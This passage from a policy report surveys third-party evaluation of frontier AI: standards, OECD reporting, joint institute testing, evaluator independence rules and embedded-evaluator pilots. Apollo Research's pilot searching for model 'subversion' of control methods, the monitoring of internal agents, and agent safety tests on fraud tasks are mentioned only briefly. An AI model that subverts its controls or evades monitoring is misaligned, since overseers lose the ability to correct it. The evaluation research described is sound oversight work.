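If a developer in Britain were about to launch a model that could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen, specialists at UK AISI might discover this before the launch, provided the developer had invited them and supplied a version without refusals. The developer would then decide what to do. In South Korea, the developer itself would have to look for the danger if the model met the decree's conditions. The ministry would learn about it from the developer's report, so a weak internal test could leave both unaware.

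In China, the developer could not lawfully open the service to the public until it had completed the assessment and filing. Chinese officials therefore have more control over a launch than officials in Britain or South Korea. But the published tests concentrate on other dangers, so the model could do very well on them. In Japan, using the institute's guides to test the model would be voluntary.

Negotiation has produced the most thorough tests of severe risks, because developers can safely share more with people who have no power to punish them. It fails when a developer refuses to cooperate. A statute or a filing rule addresses that problem, but officials still need the skill to design a good test and the legal power to act on its result. Britain already has much of this skill, so an access law would add more there than in a country that had to build an institute from nothing.

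## International standards and reporting schemes

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require a large developer's safety framework to cover how the company incorporates international standards, but none of the laws names any. An international standard is usually a document that the national members of a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have voted to adopt. ISO and IEC have published several standards on AI, but none sets out how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Governments and companies have filled part of the gap with voluntary commitments, a public questionnaire and joint tests.

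### Which documents a developer could cite

California and Illinois require a developer only to explain how it "approaches" international standards, so it could comply by explaining why it follows none. If it promises to follow one, that promise becomes enforceable, like the rest of its framework.

| Document | Subject | What following it would show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | The company has procedures for AI risks and uses them |
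| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify organisations against 42001 | The certifier knows enough about AI to do the job |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risks | The company's risk process has the usual stages |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing AI systems | The tester planned and documented its work in a recognised way |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories in any field | The laboratory can produce valid results with particular methods |

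The AI standards fit frontier models poorly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 mainly address narrow AI (systems built for a limited purpose). Risk management normally begins with a system's intended use. A company can list the intended uses of software for screening job applications, but it can't do the same for a general-purpose model, and many of the worst outcomes would come from uses the developer never intended.

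### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

Private certification bodies, not ISO, audit and certify organisations, and national accreditation bodies check that the certification bodies are competent and impartial. The general rules for certification bodies, in ISO/IEC 17021-1, provide for a three-year cycle with a surveillance audit at least once a year. Under these rules, a body that has advised a company on its management system must wait at least two years before certifying it. The Illinois act has no such waiting period for its auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements specific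 to AI, such as what auditors must know about the technology.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an accredited certificate from Schellman. A customer can infer from such a certificate that outside auditors found a working management system within the stated scope. Certification is more demanding than an Illinois audit in one respect, because the standard sets minimum requirements for the process, while an Illinois auditor mostly checks whether the developer kept promises it chose to make.

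Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company still decides how much risk to accept. Suppose two developers each discover that a new model gives novices real help with growing a pathogen. One cancels the launch, and the other releases the model with filters because its criteria allow that. Both could keep their certificates if they followed their procedures and recorded their reasons. The auditor does not have to test either model, and the standard does not require the developers to hire outside testers. Customers therefore can't use the certificates to determine which model is more dangerous.

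### Standards for testing and laboratories

ISO and IEC also publish documents on testing. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report from 2020, gives guidelines for testing AI-based systems, and ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a specification from 2025, gives a newer overview. They have planned further parts, including one on red teaming. These documents help testers choose techniques and keep proper records, but they do not set pass marks, for example for a model's knowledge of nerve agents.

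An older standard, ISO/IEC 17025, may be more useful. Laboratories that test drinking water or building materials use it to show they are competent. They must validate their methods, estimate the uncertainty in their results and, where possible, compare those results with other laboratories'. An accreditation body approves a laboratory for particular methods, so an AI evaluator might be accredited for one hacking benchmark but not for safeguard testing.

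Two problems limit the value of ISO/IEC 17025 for frontier AI. First, an AI benchmark may stop distinguishing between the best models within months, whereas a laboratory can refine a test for lead in water over many years. Second, an accredited laboratory is not necessarily a third party, because the standard is open to in-house laboratories. A developer's own testing team could seek accreditation if it could show it was impartial.

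### European harmonised standards

No harmonised standard yet covers the EU duties on frontier models, so developers still rely on the Code of Practice or their own measures. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards for the AI Act through a joint committee, but the Commission's original request concerned high-risk systems. The committee missed its first deadline in 2025, and the lack of standards was a major reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first to reach public consultation, in October 2025.

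The committee did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. One difficulty is the meaning of "risk". Ziosi and colleagues explain that ISO's general standard on risk management defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so risk can include opportunities. Safety standards focus on harm to people, as the AI Act largely does. A company could manage risk well in ISO's sense, by protecting its revenue and reputation, and still expose the public to serious danger.

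### The G7 code and its public questionnaire

The G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The code calls for both internal and independent external testing. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a questionnaire that companies can use to report how they follow the code. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, according to Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026). One asked whether a company used "external independent expertise" to identify and assess risks and, if so, how. It did not ask who the evaluators were, which version of a model they tested, how long they had or what they found.

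The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round. By 19 November 2026 the OECD had listed 60, including repeat reports from the same organisations. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, but Meta and xAI are not on the list. Many of the other participants do not develop frontier AI, such as a preparatory school in South Korea and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Version 2.0, launched in May 2026, encourages this variety by giving developers and users of AI different questions and making the form easier for small companies (OECD, 2026).

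Some companies that pledged to use the new version had not done so by 19 November. Mistral AI is not on the list, and Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025, although participants are supposed to report every 12 months.

Companies write their own answers and must attest that they are accurate to the best of their knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not verify the substance. The OECD may remove a company from its list for false answers or for conduct that contradicts its answers, but it depends on others to discover these problems.

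Two reports published on 15 April 2025 show how much the answers can differ. Asked how it classifies risks, OpenAI said in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it tracks several categories, scores models on them, and requires sufficient safeguards for any model with a "High" capability score. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answered both that question and the one about outside expertise by referring readers to its Transparency Hub.

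Linking to a hub saves a company from maintaining two accounts of the same practices, and the hub may contain more detail than a questionnaire would. But the company can change the hub at any time. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, part of that hub, now describes a compliance framework for SB 53, which California enacted more than five months after Anthropic submitted its answers. Someone who follows the 2025 links today may not see what the company disclosed then. The OECD could fix this by requiring a dated copy of every page that an answer relies on.

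### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to assess risks before deployment. Their assessments should consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as evaluations by independent evaluators or home governments. The companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks.

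A signatory can therefore meet its commitment by stating that it uses no outside evaluators, much as a developer can comply with the later American state laws by making the same disclosure.

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. In 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, out of 20 signatories. Compliance with the wording on evaluators is much harder to judge. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments because it had given UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. Their complaint about Google's openness was a good one, but the commitments do not entitle any particular institute to access before launch.

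Since then, signatories' practices have diverged. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised OpenAI's "strong external testing" and Anthropic's commitments to third-party audits. It also urged Anthropic to reverse what it called a "walk-back" on its commitments to pause. That criticism is also relevant to the Seoul commitments, in which signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic still lists the Seoul commitments on its website.

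### When several institutes test the same model

None of these schemes checks whether two competent outside testers would reach the same result. A group of government institutes has studied this question. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

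For a pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

| Institute | School maths problems, % correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
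| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

All three institutes gave the model eight worked maths examples and had it reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. After sharing their code and logs, the institutes traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer. For reading comprehension, they deliberately wrote different instructions. The American institute had the model reason before answering and spent longer refining its prompt, and its score was 9.4 points above the British one.

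Anyone who read only one institute's report would have trusted its margin of error too much. The margins on reading comprehension are below half a point, while the gap between Britain and the United States is more than 20 times as large. If a hacking test produced the same three scores and a developer's framework required extra safeguards above 80, only the American result would trigger them. The institutes could explain their differences because they shared everything, but a developer and an outside evaluator may be unable to do so if either keeps its code or test questions confidential.

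The next exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two open-weight models on prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, while staff from each institute judged the answers in languages they knew. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, but the difference was within about 10 to 15 per cent. The judging was uncertain. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and in several languages a model would give a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

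A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that it tested two agents on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. On average, one agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of cases and the other in about 23 per cent. Two other models judged the results, and people checked their verdicts. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the two models' verdicts differed from the human ones in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average.

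Errors on that scale could change the conclusion of an evaluation. A judge that is wrong on 23 per cent of 156 tasks misjudges 36 of them. If every mistake favoured the agent, a true safety rate of 46 per cent would appear as 69 per cent. In most languages the judges were too lenient. For example, they sometimes passed an agent that had started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, which people counted as partial compliance. People also disagreed about borderline cases, so the human verdicts were not a perfect reference.

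The exercise's hacking tests produced steadier results. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office agreed on a common set-up and then varied it. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, led to almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment were more troubling, because they affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the agents failed. An evaluator that did not read the transcripts might have taken some of these failures as evidence that a model was safe.

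The three exercises offer less evidence about independent testers than the list of members suggests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded each institute's role and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Several others ran their own tests in the later exercises, but Kenya and Canada have no documented role running a model in any of them. If Singapore runs the models and everyone else annotates the output, a mistake in Singapore's software can affect every language. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, is not a member.

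Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has instead started to write guidance. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on NIST's draft and is aimed at third-party evaluators. It recommends scoring every model in the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find the most a model can do. It also recommends recording each change to a prompt and checking automated scores against human judgments on a sample. If the three institutes had followed this advice in 2024, their reading scores would still have differed, but a reader could have seen why.

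The guide covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out safeguard testing, agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results, which make up much of the work on severe risks. After meeting in Seoul in July 2026, members planned to focus on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

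### How well standards protect independence

Ziosi and colleagues argue that risk management standards mention independent review but offer little guidance on how to secure it. IEC 31010, on risk assessment techniques, calls for "independent review processes" to check an analysis. ISO's broader standards refer more loosely to communicating with or involving outsiders. A developer could satisfy such wording by using a reviewer that it chose, paid and could prevent from publishing. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that many assessments described as external have worked roughly this way.

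This criticism of the risk standards is fair, but other standards contain much firmer rules. One is the two-year wait in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Another is in ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, which bars fully independent ("Type A") inspectors from designing, making, supplying or owning the kind of thing they inspect. A legislature that wanted independent evaluators could borrow these rules instead of inventing its own.

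The company being evaluated usually selects and pays the evaluator. The remedies that Ziosi and colleagues collect include public or pooled funding, a regulator's list of auditors with rotating assignments, and a legal right to publish critical findings. A standards body could write rules for rotation, but it cannot tax developers or protect an evaluator from a lawsuit. The funding and the right to publish therefore need legislation, or at least a binding agreement among developers.

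Evaluators can depend on others for access as well as money. Adan and colleagues ask whether evaluators can run and repeat their tests without someone else's permission. They describe an African research group that tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI. The group designed its own benchmark but could not count on repeating the work when the next model came out. In the 12 African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who controlled a test's design were at most partly independent unless they also controlled the resources to run it. The researchers concede that this result follows partly from their definition of independence. It still suggests a practical rule, missing from most standards, that an evaluator's access should last beyond a single test.

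Ziosi and colleagues see no consensus yet on how much access evaluators need, but they classify independence as a problem of implementation. That seems right, since few people would defend using a reviewer who fears losing the next contract. But implementation will be difficult while so few organisations can do the work. A regulator that rotated evaluators every year would sometimes have to replace an experienced team with a weaker one, and the new team would spend part of its time learning how the developer's systems work.

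## Standards written by evaluators, and evaluators inside companies

When no law or international standard sets the terms of an outside evaluation, the developer usually sets them, because it chooses the evaluators and controls what they see. Brundage and colleagues write that contracts are negotiated individually, that their terms rarely become public, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator who holds out for better terms may lose the job to one who doesn't. Evaluators have therefore begun to write shared minimum conditions, which they can cite in negotiations and readers can use to judge finished reports.

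### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The main set of conditions for evaluators' work is AEF-1, a standard published on 4 December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that tests AI models, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the standard's first users.

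Under AEF-1, the company that provides the system must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including certain shareholdings and any staff who work for the company or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares these rules with conflict-of-interest policies in science and medicine and argues that they have gaps. The checklist asks only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the company, so someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can answer no. METR answered no for an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was in talks about a job there. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

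Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR apparently disclosed a conflict that the checklist question missed. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts probably required that disclosure. But a less careful evaluator could answer every checklist question truthfully and still leave out such a conflict. The forum could easily fix this by adding a look-back period and a question about job offers.

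AEF-1 also leaves a gap for competitors. It bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but a rival could do so as long as the evaluator disclosed the rival's stake. Such an evaluator might exaggerate the company's problems, or see secrets that its owner would like to have. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Disclosure seems enough for a small stake, but a ban on outright control by rivals would be safer.

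Bak-Coleman's most serious objection is that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. No checklist can remove that incentive, because everyone who hopes to do the work again has it.

### The open letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, several chief executives promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, or supported the idea. The forum responded on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 people have now signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories run evaluation organisations that would gain work if companies agreed. They set five conditions:

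1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, after a time-limited process for redactions.
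4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such results.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. But "intellectual property" could cover a lot inside an AI company, including most details of how it trains its models, so the time limit may matter as much as the list of permitted reasons.

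The condition on other business could exclude some large firms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI. If much of that work involves Anthropic's models, Accenture would fail the letter's test of independence, even if its evaluators were good.

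Using several organisations makes the result less likely to depend on one mistake or one friendly evaluator. When three government institutes tested the same model in 2024, they got noticeably different scores, and readers learned this only because all three published. Using several organisations would help less if a company gave each one a separate part of the work, because none could then check another's findings.

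### Frontier AI auditing and its assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues use the word "audit" more broadly than the Illinois act does. Their auditor has deep access to non-public information, checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. The role combines the work of an evaluator and a compliance auditor. The auditor would also compare a vague safety framework with industry best practice, which an Illinois auditor would not do.

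The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. They would cover much more than the catastrophic risks in the state laws.

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit:

| Level | What the auditor does | Recommended use |
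|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly examines a particular system | A starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and examines the company's systems, processes and risks more fully | Pilots, because it is not yet feasible |
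| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Pilots after those for AAL-3, because it is not yet feasible |

Suppose a company states that only 30 employees can copy its model weights. An AAL-1 auditor might accept the company's list of names. At AAL-2, the auditor might compare the list with access records and interview some of the people listed. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that nobody had altered the records or hidden another copy of the weights, which helps explain why that level is out of reach.

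AAL-1 corresponds to best practice in January 2026, so even the starting point would be an improvement at many companies. A level describes how thorough the audit was, and a company could do badly in an AAL-2 audit. Customers may mistake the level for a grade.

Most assessments fall well short of what Brundage and colleagues want:

| Subject | Common practice in January 2026 | Proposed practice |
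|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public information and products | Model internals, training processes, use of computing power, governance records and staff interviews |
| Scope | Mostly individual models or systems | The whole company, including its internal use of AI |
| Methods | Developers can influence the scope and timing | Auditors choose the methods and criteria, and companies can correct factual errors |
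| Terms | Private, individually negotiated contracts | Standard terms, disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors |
| Lifespan | A finding about one moment, which can soon go out of date | Findings that lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, with new reviews after major changes |
| Readers | The developer can influence what the public sees | A full report for the board and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version for others |

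The rule on lapsed findings is particularly useful. If an auditor approved a model on the assumption that it had no internet access, the approval would end when the company gave it access. An annual audit under the Illinois act has no such rule, so its conclusions could be out of date for months.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit body to check the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees American accounting firms that audit listed companies. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. California's register of auditors, by comparison, requires no test of competence. Insurers and government buyers could create demand for audits by requiring one before covering or buying a product.

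The paper has more than 40 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Many work for organisations that would carry out or benefit from audits. This commercial interest is a reason to look carefully at proposals that would create paid work, but it matters less for the waiting periods and disclosure rules, which would make the authors' work harder.

### What evaluators gain by working inside a company

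*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers give outsiders access to their live systems, staff and documents. Its main argument is that an evaluator who tests a model through an interface can learn what the model does, but not whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved while being used internally. The paper focuses on how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models remain aligned throughout their development.

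If a company uses software to detect dangerous behaviour by its agents, an outside evaluator could read a description of the software and perhaps test a copy. An evaluator inside the company could check whether the software covers every important agent, and whether the right person receives the alerts and acts on them. If an employee mentioned an agent that the documents left out, the evaluator could look into it that afternoon.

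Working on site can also improve security, because a company can show its most sensitive material in a supervised room, on its own computers, without sending it to anyone. But the evaluator will see and overhear more than the assessment requires. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, background checks and limits on what evaluators can take away. They also acknowledge that developers' staff must spend time on the assessment, and that it may uncover misconduct that leads to legal trouble.

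They want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company would have to give a specific reason for withholding any information an evaluator requested. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and the company would publish its response to the recommendations. Eventually, evaluators should be able to take particularly serious concerns to a government body if nothing else works.

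Inspectors already work on site in other industries, including nuclear power, banking and meat production. Federal rules give resident inspectors at American nuclear plants the same access as regular employees, and national bank examiners can question a bank's officers under oath. Those inspectors work for the government, and a plant or bank cannot send them away because it dislikes their findings. Evaluators embedded in AI companies are currently there only with the company's permission. The precedents show that a company can operate with inspectors on site, but they are much weaker evidence that inspection works when the company can end it.

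An embedded evaluator may also grow too close to the company. Someone who spends months beside its engineers will learn how the systems work, but may also come to like the engineers, adopt their assumptions, or hope to join them. After six months, the evaluator may no longer notice an exception to a safeguard that a newcomer might question. Rotating evaluators would help, although each replacement would need time to learn the systems.

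Waiting periods before an evaluator can change jobs would also help, but their effect depends on which employers they cover. Charnock and colleagues suggest them to protect a company's secrets, while Brundage and colleagues want them to protect auditors' independence. A contract that stopped evaluators only from joining competitors would protect secrets but weaken independence, because the company under evaluation might then be the only frontier developer that could hire them. For comparison, US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job with a bank they supervised.

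### What developers have promised and begun

Dario Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing to admit evaluators.

Anthropic says it wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish reasoned conclusions instead. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices. Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes'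 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. The terms that the evaluators have disclosed vary considerably:

| Evaluator and company | People and time | Access | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, under what Amodei promised would be an ongoing arrangement | "Employee-like" | Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions but can redact sensitive information |
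| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Limited access covering training, evaluations and internal use | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected evaluations and a large number of past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

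Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for "subversion", a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. The team will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning.

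Several researchers complained that OpenAI had promised more, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They have a good case, since Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether Transluce can see more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge. The pilots may still satisfy the weaker commitment in the White House accord, and OpenAI presents them as doing so.

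OpenAI might reasonably want to test the arrangement before it opens more systems. It and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. If that assessment brings broader access, the pilot will look like a sensible first step.

Developers have generally favoured a more limited role for outsiders. In guidance from August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include leading developers, describes risk assessment as the job of internal teams, who first assess a model's capabilities and then the measures that reduce its risks. Outsiders can support either stage by confirming the company's findings, applying independent methods, or supplying expertise the company lacks.

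This division of labour has some merit, because a company's staff know its systems best, and a specialist in nuclear weapons may be able to answer one question well without auditing the whole company. But the guidance recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", and the developer decides when that is. It also starts from the company's own assessment, so outsiders may never examine a risk that the company has overlooked.

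In September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but it would be harder to justify for a finding that managers had ignored a warning, because publishing that early would not help an attacker.

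### When the conditions conflict

The letter's signatories ask for both deep access and freedom to publish, but the more an evaluator sees, the more reason the company has to control the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

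Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, and it could be a safety reason too if faster competitors would take less care. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

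The agreement gave METR one important protection, the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any of METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table how much they are taking on trust, though it does not replace the evidence. Anthropic's right to redact was still broader than the one in the letter, since it covered any non-public information.

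Despite its deep access, METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. One disagreement is limited evidence of independence, though, because outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator with nothing to lose would have been harsher.

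The conflict between access and publication is even sharper in Transluce's agreement. Transluce's staff can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders rarely get to do, but Transluce cannot publish any results on such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and could act on them. The public will learn only about released models, although risks from internal use are a main reason for placing evaluators inside companies.

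Transluce also shows how hard it is to keep money and access separate. It takes no payment from OpenAI, so it has no fee to lose, but OpenAI provides the computing power and workspace, approves the staff, and will have to agree to any fuller assessment. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refused, which would make it more embarrassing for the company to restrict access quietly.

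Independence can also conflict with expertise. Many of the people who understand frontier AI systems have worked for the companies that build them. Excluding them for four years would leave evaluators with too few qualified staff. Requiring them to disclose past jobs and barring them from evaluating work they once managed seems a better compromise.

Some proposals would change who pays evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, in Tech Policy Press, proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. No single company could then punish an evaluator by withholding payment, but developers might still influence the fund together. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* suggests a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would be more independent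 if developers did not control its board. Donations would avoid developers' money, but they are unpredictable. Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

None of these funding plans would give evaluators a right of access. Just after Anthropic admitted METR's team, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight. So far it has produced real scrutiny, but oversight usually implies that the company cannot end the scrutiny at will. A contract could come closer to oversight by fixing the length of the assessment, limiting the grounds on which the company can end it early and requiring the company to publish its reasons if it does.

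Access alone does not guarantee good findings. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a secret model. CDT warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than people. An embedded evaluator with a respected name could have that effect if its report were heavily redacted.

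Companies can reduce this danger by using evaluators with different kinds of access. An embedded team could examine internal models and accept some redactions, while outside researchers tested the released models and published everything they safely could. If the outside researchers found that a released model behaved much worse than the embedded team had reported, the company's board would have good reason to ask why.

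## What outside evaluators have received and what changed

Outsiders run a minority of the evaluations that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards, and traced each cited evaluation to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal, leaving about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card. The same few organisations tested models for several developers, and some received money from the developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The study could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclosed, so it may have missed other ties.

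### Nine developers compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the outside testing that nine developers arranged for their flagship models before release. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. A panel of seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, which covers both a company's own tests and outside tests.

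| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access disclosed | Longest test | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Pre-release versions, with the full chain of thought | Not disclosed | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI, Gray Swan and FAR.AI | Helpful-only version | Two to three weeks | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Safety filters off | Two to three weeks | C+ |
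| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI and Frontier Design | Helpful-only version | Not disclosed | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None | None | None | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | F |
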